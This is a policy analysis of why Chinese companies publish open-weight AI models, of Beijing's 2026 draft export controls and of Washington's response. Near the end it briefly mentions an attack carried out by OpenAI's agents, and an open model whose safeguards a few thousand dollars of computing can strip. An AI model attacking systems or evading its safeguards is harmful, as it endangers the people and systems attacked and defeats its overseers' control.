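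Alibaba has published Qwen models since 2023 in many sizes, some small enough to run on a laptop. Few developers have the hardware for a model as large as R1, which helps explain why so many build on Qwen instead. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, estimated that Chinese models made up about 17% of the site's downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models about 16%. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because an automated test may download the same model every night, while a hospital may download one once and use it for years.

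The releases of 2026 were larger and closer to the frontier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and is released under the MIT licence (Nanfengchuang 南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026). Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It was close to the best American models at coding but well behind them at hacking. In October, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to download at about the time Beijing announced its draft export rules (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

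Beijing evidently doesn't require companies to publish their weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs, but some leading Chinese models are closed, including Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

### How a company earns money from a free model

A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Most customers would rather pay someone else by the query, and the developer is an obvious choice.

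However, the MIT licence lets an American cloud company run DeepSeek's model on its own chips and keep all the revenue. The developer's main advantages over such competitors are that it knows the model best and can start selling it first. Moonshot, for example, had K3 to itself for 11 days before it published the weights.

Some developers attach conditions. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2, in July 2025, it added a clause to the MIT licence requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This brings Moonshot publicity but no money. A developer that wants to keep the revenue can leave its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and publish smaller ones as free samples.

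Alibaba can also profit indirectly through its large cloud business. Webster suggests that Qwen users might buy more from China's cloud companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot have depended more on investors. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Nanfengchuang reports that Moonshot has finished its last private funding round and plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Public shareholders may be less patient with a company that gives its main product to competitors, so Moonshot's first big release after the listing will be a good test of whether this business model works.

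### Which motives depend on rivalry with the United States?

Of the reasons Chinese companies publish their weights, the chip shortage is the one most directly tied to rivalry between states, since American export controls cause much of it. Webster points out that companies with few chips struggle to serve their users while also training their next models. Suppose a company has enough chips for one million users, and five million people want its model. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can serve the remaining four million. The company earns nothing from them, but it could not have served them anyway. If it had enough chips to serve them itself, it would lose those sales by publishing.

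So American chip controls may be helping to keep Chinese models open. The November restrictions on rented chips should strengthen this motive, although they may also leave Chinese companies with fewer new models to publish. Alibaba's example gives the argument some support, because it has its own data centres and keeps some strong models closed. But Alibaba was famous long before it made AI models, so it also needs the publicity less than a start-up does.

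Companies would want a good reputation even without rivalry between states. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in July 2024 that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness earns a company respect and helps it attract people. He also thought a closed model would give only a short-lived advantage. Liang said this six months before R1 made DeepSeek famous, so he wasn't inventing a reason for its success afterwards. Webster thinks the attention DeepSeek received after R1 showed other Chinese start-ups how much an open release could help them find investors and staff. Meta began giving Llama's weights to researchers in 2023 without facing any chip embargo, which also suggests that companies don't need a foreign rival to see benefits in openness.

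Rivalry between states only partly explains why open weights help Chinese companies win trust abroad. A bank in Frankfurt can run an open Chinese model on its own servers, so its customers' data never reaches China and nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. Political tension makes this protection more valuable, but a careful bank would want something similar from any foreign supplier. Self-hosting also doesn't remove every reason for distrust. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so the bank's copy might still avoid questions about Taiwan. He also suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably. That is plausible, but showing it would require surveys of developers before and after they adopted a Chinese model.

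Open weights also put pressure on American prices. When many hosts offer the same model, competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and OpenAI and Anthropic find it harder to charge much more for models that are only slightly better. Webster thinks this may appeal to leaders in Beijing who want to retaliate against the chip controls. Chinese companies have an ordinary commercial motive to undercut expensive competitors, but they could do that with a cheap API while keeping their weights secret. The wish to undercut American companies therefore explains their low prices better than their decision to publish weights.

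Feedback from outside developers is probably more a side benefit of publishing weights than a reason to do it. Outsiders find faults, adapt models to new hardware and publish improvements that the original company can use. But the company also loses information, because it can see what its API customers ask and where the model fails them, while people who download the weights don't have to report anything.

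The Chinese government began encouraging openness before the chip controls. Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to the national AI plan of July 2017. Its drafters could not have foreseen today's language models, and meant open-source software and the sharing of technical advances in general. Officials probably became more enthusiastic about open weights after R1, because the model put China closer to the frontier than most people abroad had believed. Webster suspects that it surprised much of the Chinese government too. Official encouragement makes it safer for a company to publish its weights, but the company still needs another reason to give away an expensive product.

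If the rivalry ended and Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, start-ups would probably still publish some models to get noticed. But more of them would stop once they were well known and could serve their own customers.

### What Xi said in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, the day after K3 went on sale, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners concluded that China had decided to back open weights whatever the risks.

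Webster thinks they misread the speech. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development favoured openness, but the second called for more awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better measures to "guard against loss of control". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that "control" here covers more than an AI system going rogue. The pairing is familiar. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and a 2023 Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to emphasising both equally. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

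This reading is convincing, because the speech endorses two aims without ranking them, which leaves officials without guidance when the aims conflict. The releases Beijing allowed are better evidence of its policy than the speech. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days later. As Webster points out, the government could have stopped it, by law or otherwise, so officials evidently did not consider K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 too dangerous to publish.

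Officials were nevertheless discussing limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, which began in June, about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which also involved the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

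### What the October draft covers

China already had a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that nobody may export a banned technology, a restricted one needs a licence, and companies may export any other technology without a licence but must register the contract. "Export" means moving technology from China to a foreign country through trade, investment or cooperation, so it includes selling a patent or a whole company as well as sending files. China revises the catalogue often. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that several battery technologies were added in July 2025, and interprets this as a sign that China was confident that it led the world in them.

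In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The announcement itself contains no numerical thresholds, which are in an annex. Nanfengchuang and the ministry's own explanations give these main AI items:

| Technology | Ban on export | Licence needed |
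|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on China's "important data", or above a threshold for size or ability |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other high-performance agents, such as those that can plan 20 or more steps accurately |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find vulnerabilities |
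| Chips and clusters | None | Designs for advanced chips, for example at 14 nanometres or below; technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |

A large model needs a licence if it meets any one of three conditions: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its ability ranks in the world's top ten. Early accounts differ on whether a model must reach or exceed the first two figures, which would matter only for a model exactly at a threshold. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天, 2026), a social-media account with links to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that a model had to exceed them. Nanfengchuang's version uses "≥", which is consistent with the headline summary in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), where the restriction starts at 2 trillion parameters.

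It matters much more that a model needs a licence if it meets any one of the conditions. K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Nanfengchuang. V4-Pro is smaller, but the magazine places it in the global top ten, so a model like it would still need a licence. The compute threshold looks less important for now because it is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

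The top-ten condition will be the hardest to apply, because rankings often differ, as they did on K3, and a model can drop out of the top ten within weeks. But without this condition, a company could avoid needing a licence by training a model under 2 trillion parameters more efficiently, even if the model was good enough to compete with the best American ones.

The "important data" condition gives officials more discretion, because it applies to a model of any size and outsiders usually can't see what a company trained its model on. If Beijing wanted to hold back a model that met none of the numerical thresholds, this would be the easiest reason to give.

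### Open weights, APIs and copies installed abroad

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it reaches foreign users. The ministry's spokesperson set out the main cases in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | Outside the rules |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | Outside the rules |
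| As weights that are already public | Outside the rules |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministry describes the automatic licence with a phrase that means roughly "report and export at once", so Moonshot could publish a successor to K3 after a formality. It could sell access to the model worldwide without a licence. But it would have to apply for an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model in, for example, a Saudi oil company's data centre.

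The American order of June 2026 did almost the opposite. It restricted access to two hosted models, while published weights stayed outside the export rules. China's draft is about whether the technology itself leaves the country. API customers never receive the weights, so the exemption makes sense on that principle, and it also protects the companies' revenue.

The draft could still tilt companies slightly towards closed models, because a company would have to report to the ministry and wait for a licence before publishing a powerful model's weights, but wouldn't have to ask the ministry for anything if it sold the model only through its API. The effect would be small if licences really are automatic. But if officials started asking questions, a company with chips to spare might decide that publishing wasn't worth the trouble.

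An automatic licence presumably wouldn't help a model in the banned class, since banned technologies cannot leave China at all. It is also unclear how the cyber items would apply to general-purpose models. K3 can find vulnerabilities, as any good coding model can, though it is not a hacking tool. If officials counted every such model as vulnerability-finding technology, most future releases would need a licence whatever their size. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly want to know whether clearer practical guidance will follow.

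### Registration and the first two companies

The ministries introduced registration before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on a government website. According to the Ministry of Commerce, this applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology to foreigners, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. The requirement also covers exports already in progress. CCTV News (央视新闻) reports that exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

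On the form, the applicant states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. These questions suit the sale of a battery process to a factory in Hungary much better than an open release, which anyone with an internet connection can download for free. But an open licence permits foreigners to use Chinese technology, so a new release seems to fall within the second case.

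DeepSeek evidently thought so. Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released open-source technology and licensed its use abroad. The report did not identify the models, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the episode. English-language reports made this sound more like official permission. Stan quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", under a headline saying they were "cleared" to take models abroad. The announcement requires companies to register before they export, but it doesn't mention approval. The episode suggests that two well-known companies could register quickly under the interim system. It is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a model that worried them.

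The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have been published by early December, so the interim registration would still be in force.

The rules so far are much closer to light registration than to the strictest option in the June talks, which would have kept the best future models in China. Companies may have helped bring this about. The lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept adjusting the AI items since the first draft some months earlier, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian has an interest in presenting the rules as friendly to business, but its report is consistent with the exemptions for APIs and open releases, which a company like Alibaba would have asked for.

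### Are the rules about bargaining power?

China officially describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country, but some Chinese commentary is franker. Nanfengchuang says the control list gives China both a bargaining chip and a bottom line in negotiations over international AI governance. Yuyuan Tantian expects the list to give China more say in the global contest over technology.

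An episode from 2020 supports this view. That August, Donald Trump ordered an end to transactions with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which pressed the company to sell the app's American business. Three weeks later, China added "personalized information push service technology" to its restricted list, as Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* recounts. The term describes the kind of algorithm TikTok uses to choose videos, so ByteDance would have needed Beijing's permission to sell it. China could therefore block a deal that Washington was trying to force.

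A more recent case is Manus, an AI agent from a start-up with Chinese roots that became popular in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks and banned the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. According to Nanfengchuang, the affair did much to shape the new rules. The rules fit the case well, since a company now has to register before a listed technology comes under foreign control. Much of the announcement therefore seems to be about stopping American companies from buying Chinese ones, and to have little to do with free downloads.

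The draft is also less neutral between countries than Yuyuan Tantian suggests by contrasting it with American rules that treat countries differently. The ministry promises easier exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted. Beijing could use that preference to reward countries for joining.

Open weights, however, give China little leverage over Washington. China can't withhold K3 from Americans now that anyone can download it. It could threaten to stop future releases, but while that would hurt American start-ups that build on Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would be glad to lose a cheap competitor. Stopping would also hurt Chinese companies that rely on open releases for publicity. China has more leverage over things that America can't easily get elsewhere, which probably include some of the battery and solar technologies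 in the catalogue. The bargaining view is therefore more convincing for the catalogue as a whole than for its treatment of open models.

### What could make Beijing clamp down?

Webster considers which risks might lead Chinese officials to stop companies publishing their weights. He thinks they are unlikely to do so out of fear that dissidents could use open models to escape censorship and organise against the Communist Party, though people often suggest this. Even with an AI model, anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The strongest models also need hardware that few dissidents could buy or hide. If discontent became too widespread for the police to contain, he argues, the party would be in danger with or without AI.

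Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. A criminal gang could download a Chinese model and use it against a Chinese hospital or power company. Officials seem to have this danger in mind. In the October draft, the ministry's main example of a technology it would ban is AI that writes malicious code, which it fears could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems.

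Yuyuan Tantian defends openness by arguing that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so publishing the weights lets many more researchers and governments look for problems and build safety tools. That is true, and it is an advantage over closed models, which outsiders can test only on the developer's terms. But if researchers find a serious danger a week after publication, nobody can recall the copies. It would be safer to let outsiders test the most capable models before their weights are public.

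Officials could be relaxed about K3 because it was far behind the best American models at hacking. They will face a harder decision when a Chinese company wants to publish a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. If the trend from before the November restrictions continued, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general capabilities in about March 2027, though they might take longer to match it at hacking.

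If Beijing is mainly worried about security, it should start delaying releases at about that point, whatever the state of its relations with Washington. If it mainly wants bargaining power, licences should become easier to get when negotiations with the United States go well and harder when they go badly. Outsiders may struggle to see either pattern, because officials could take longer over each licence while the company sells the model through its API and describes this as a business decision. Foreign developers would notice that fewer weights were appearing, but they couldn't easily tell whether the government or the company was holding them back.

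## How has the United States responded to Chinese open weights?

The US government has responded mainly by encouraging American companies to publish their own weights. In July 2026 officials debated banning Chinese models from the American market but backed away, and Congress has concentrated on keeping Chinese models out of government. In 2023, by contrast, competition with China was one of the main arguments for keeping American weights secret.

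### How the China argument changed sides

In 2023 and 2024 the best open-weight models were American, so concern about China centered on how its companies and armed forces could use them. The Chinese start-up 01.AI used the architecture of Meta's Llama for a model it released in November 2023. A year later Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, though that model had only 13 billion parameters and was far from the frontier. In March 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla argued against open release by asking whether anyone would open source the Manhattan Project. He was an early backer of OpenAI, which sold closed models.

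Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited China as a reason to release models openly. In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", he argued that closing models would not stop China from getting them, since its spies could steal files small enough to fit on a thumb drive. He said secrecy would leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best models, while American universities and start-ups went without. He also gave business reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform as it had depended on Apple's phones.

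A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence about their marginal risk to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act.

Both sides of the debate over open weights had assumed that the leading open models would be American. After the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, an American company could still withhold its own weights from China, but the rest of the world would have a good, free Chinese model anyway.

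### American companies start publishing again

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models might become global standards in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value", and that the government should support them. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models.

Two weeks later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Shortly after R1 appeared, Sam Altman had said he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. The company presented the release as a way to expand "democratic AI rails". Altman told CNBC that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was one factor in the decision but not the only one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since many of its customers already used other companies' open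 models and it had none to offer them. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights secret. Competition with China may explain why OpenAI released any open weights, but safety and revenue better explain why it chose the weaker models.

Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, has a simpler commercial motive. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for chips. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in the American start-up Reflection AI, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Reflection released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October 2026. Chinese open models that run on Nvidia's chips also create demand for them, which helps explain why Nvidia has promoted American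 models without wanting to ban Chinese ones.

Meta changed direction twice. Earlier in 2026 it broke with its Llama strategy by launching Muse Spark as a closed model, as *Life After Llama* describes. Meta cited safety as its reason for withholding the weights, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics chip. It also promised to open the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days before.

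Zuckerberg published another essay with Muse Glimmer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes him as writing that America and its allies should lead in open models, and that foreign laboratories had an advantage because American ones faced more restrictions on training data. Looser rules on data would help Meta even if it had no Chinese competitors. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) interprets the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers that other companies make. Chinese companies were already publishing the leading open models when Meta closed Muse Spark, so the threat from China alone had not been enough to keep Meta's models open.

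### Amazon's Ergo

The strongest American open-weight model so far is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters. Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). In its own announcement, Amazon emphasised that customers could control the model by running it on their own hardware and adapting it with their own data.

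Amazon's commercial interest in Ergo comes from its cloud business. It designed the model together with one of its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) relays doubts about how easily other companies will be able to run it at first, so customers who choose Ergo have a reason to rent Amazon's computers. Amazon also promises customers faster, cheaper coding, though The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) points to trade-offs in performance and licence terms.

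Amazon (2026) published these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM-5.3 (China) | Muse Spark Open (US) | Opus 5.5 (US, closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's own unpublished tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 |

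Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on all three public tests and lost only on the tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses. Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training data and considers them the most objective measure, but it also chose the tasks, and outsiders can't rerun them.

Every open-weight model that Amazon compared did worse on these unseen tasks than on DeepSWE, while the two newest closed models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did better. Ergo scored three points above Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 20 points below it on Amazon's tasks. These results suggest that public tests understate how far open models trail the frontier, whichever country they come from. Ergo has made the United States competitive with China in open weights, but neither country's open models match the best closed ones.

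### The fight of July 2026

According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), some officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025. The list is a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts what Americans may export to a company. They also considered a security warning, new supply-chain rules, and an order that would have made American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues, including Sriram Krishnan, had left, and the launch of Kimi K3 renewed interest in such measures.

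About a week after Moonshot launched K3, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Moonshot denied the accusation. The timing supports its denial, because Fable 5 had gone on sale only about 18 days before K3 came out. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

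Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating what to do. The options included sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to a New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national-security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies, both preparing to go public, would use the government to secure their position.

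Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on 24 July (full text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The signatories argued that open weights let small businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, and let defenders run and inspect models as capable as the ones attackers use. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from the unlawful copying of closed models.

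James (2026) noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, though Anthropic was not among them. OpenAI's signature is easier to understand because the letter doesn't mention China, so a company could sign it and still support measures against Chinese developers in particular. DoorDash also signed, and had a more direct interest because it uses a Kimi model for some internal tasks.

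Anthropic has opposed a blanket ban on open weights, according to Just Security. It wants measures to stop companies based in "an authoritarian state" from distilling American models, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. The list of signatories fits his view well, though a company's financial interest in an argument doesn't make the argument wrong.

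The administration backed down and turned to making American models more competitive. Its framework for testing new models, which it finished in early August, is voluntary and explicitly places no restrictions on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### What has the government adopted?

| Measure | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models, or on American clouds that work with their makers | Officials debated it in July and dropped it |
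| Entity List additions over distillation | None by mid-November |
| Warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation by six Chinese companies | Published in September |
| China FIREWALL Act, to keep Chinese models out of the federal government | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill, to keep them out of the Defense Department | In the Senate version in October; not law |
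| Requirement for companies to disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

In a September warning, intelligence agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The warning was a softer version of an idea officials had shelved in 2025. It described how Chinese companies train their models but didn't forbid anyone to use them.

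In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to blacklist some Chinese companies. The White House may have held back because Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September. But Malay Mail (2026) had reported in June that the Bureau of Industry and Security was adding few companies of any kind to the Entity List, so the delay may have had little to do with AI. Anthropic also strengthened its own defences, and said in October that it had cut by 90 to 99 per cent the reasoning text a distiller could extract. Zhou notes that David Sacks thought such defences reduced the need for government action.

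Putting Moonshot on the Entity List might not have changed much for American users, because the list controls what Americans send to a company, and a person who downloads weights sends nothing. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to the list in January 2025, yet in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models had refused. A listing could still hurt Moonshot by cutting it off from American technology and making cautious customers nervous.

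### Do users care where a model comes from?

Chinese models have gained users quickly, although no measure covers the whole market. Chinese models were the three most used in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many companies' models, according to a Reuters report, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). An earlier study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models averaged only about 13% of the site's traffic over the year to November 2025.

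OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ranking models individually can also mislead. If three Chinese models each had 10% of the traffic, they could take the top three places even though a dozen American models shared the other 70%.

Another measure is how many new models people build on Chinese ones. Stanford researchers found that 63% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base, although Chinese models' share of downloads over the preceding year was 17%. Many derivatives are small experiments that nobody uses, but some become important products. Composer 2, the coding model in the American programming tool Cursor, is a version of Moonshot's Kimi, though most Cursor users probably didn't consider Moonshot when they chose the tool.

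Price and quality seem to matter more than nationality to most American users of Chinese models. Even Representatives Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who lead a congressional investigation of the subject, acknowledged in a July letter to DoorDash that American companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and greater customisation (the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). Reuters found in September that a US government website was also using a Chinese model, made by Alibaba, to help people search proposed federal regulations.

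Some companies consider a model's origin, at least when they face outside scrutiny. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, told Reuters that it relied "overwhelmingly" on American models and ran the Chinese ones only through American providers. It was mainly controlling where its data went, which a company can do without giving up the model. Officials who want companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI hope that embarrassment will do more to discourage it. That might work on a well-known consumer brand, but probably not on a start-up whose customers have never asked where its models come from.

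### Which policies are on offer?

Hardly anyone argues publicly for a complete ban. Bessent's sanctions would come closest. The best argument for them is in the November report by Garbarino and Moolenaar for the Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Garbarino and Moolenaar think models will be harder to remove, because people can copy them, rename them and build them into other products.

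The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a model that a company runs itself. Huawei could keep sending software updates to its equipment, whereas Moonshot has no access to a copy of K3 on an American company's server, though the weights could already contain a hidden flaw. A ban would also be very hard to enforce against people who had already downloaded the files, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes. Khawam argues that controls can still work at certain chokepoints. Few organisations own enough chips to run a model of K3's size, so the government could reach most users through cloud providers, but this would not work for small models.

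Keeping Chinese models out of government is easier to defend, because any customer may decide what it buys. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota propose this in the FIREWALL Act, which would also cover software built on Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Garbarino and Moolenaar would go further and bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure. It is hard to define a Chinese model. Section 1651 would cover models that derive substantially from a Chinese model's weights or outputs. DeepSeek built some of its small R1 models on Meta's Llama, so a contractor could break the rule with a model whose original weights were American. Many suppliers won't know whether the models they use derive from Chinese ones.

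*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the government to make safer American open models a national priority. Subsidies are one way to do this, and the July letter asked for two kinds: more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and shared datasets and testing tools. If users choose on price and quality, a better American model will win them over more reliably than a warning about China. But Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have published models for their own commercial reasons, so some of the money might pay for what companies would do anyway. Chinese companies could also download the subsidized models, which revives the worry of 2023.

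Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a bargain between Congress and the leading laboratories in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. Congress would grant it to those that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. Developers could then plan around American releases, which have so far been irregular. However, laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, which publishing the weights would make easier. A company that valued secrecy more than legal protection would decline the offer, and one that accepted would want to publish the weakest model that counted as "capable".

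Sacks would rather leave the market alone. In July he accused the leading closed laboratories, which he called "already a duopoly" by revenue, of asking the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Zuckerberg also opposes restricting foreign open models, according to Fortune (2026), though he wants the US government to remove obstacles for American ones. Their best evidence is that open models already give American companies cheap AI for routine work and, in one case, helped Hugging Face during an attack when closed models refused to.

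The most serious objection concerns what the next free model will be able to do. Garbarino and Moolenaar cite a September finding by an unnamed American developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. The developer may compete with Zhipu, and the comparison covers only one part of hacking. But government testers also judged the model the most capable open-weight one at hacking so far, and a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to remove its safeguards. Just Security proposes requiring every capable model, American or Chinese, to pass the same safety tests before anyone may offer it on the American market. This would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed.

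## Does withholding weights slow a rival down?

Withholding a model's weights slows a rival only if the rival has no other quick way to get an equally good model. The leading Chinese laboratories build their own models, so an American company that keeps its weights secret can expect to delay them by a few weeks in some abilities and perhaps a year in others. It may delay other people for much longer, including petty criminals who could never train a model themselves, but also the hospitals and volunteer programmers who have to defend software against attack.

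### Who has another way to get the ability?

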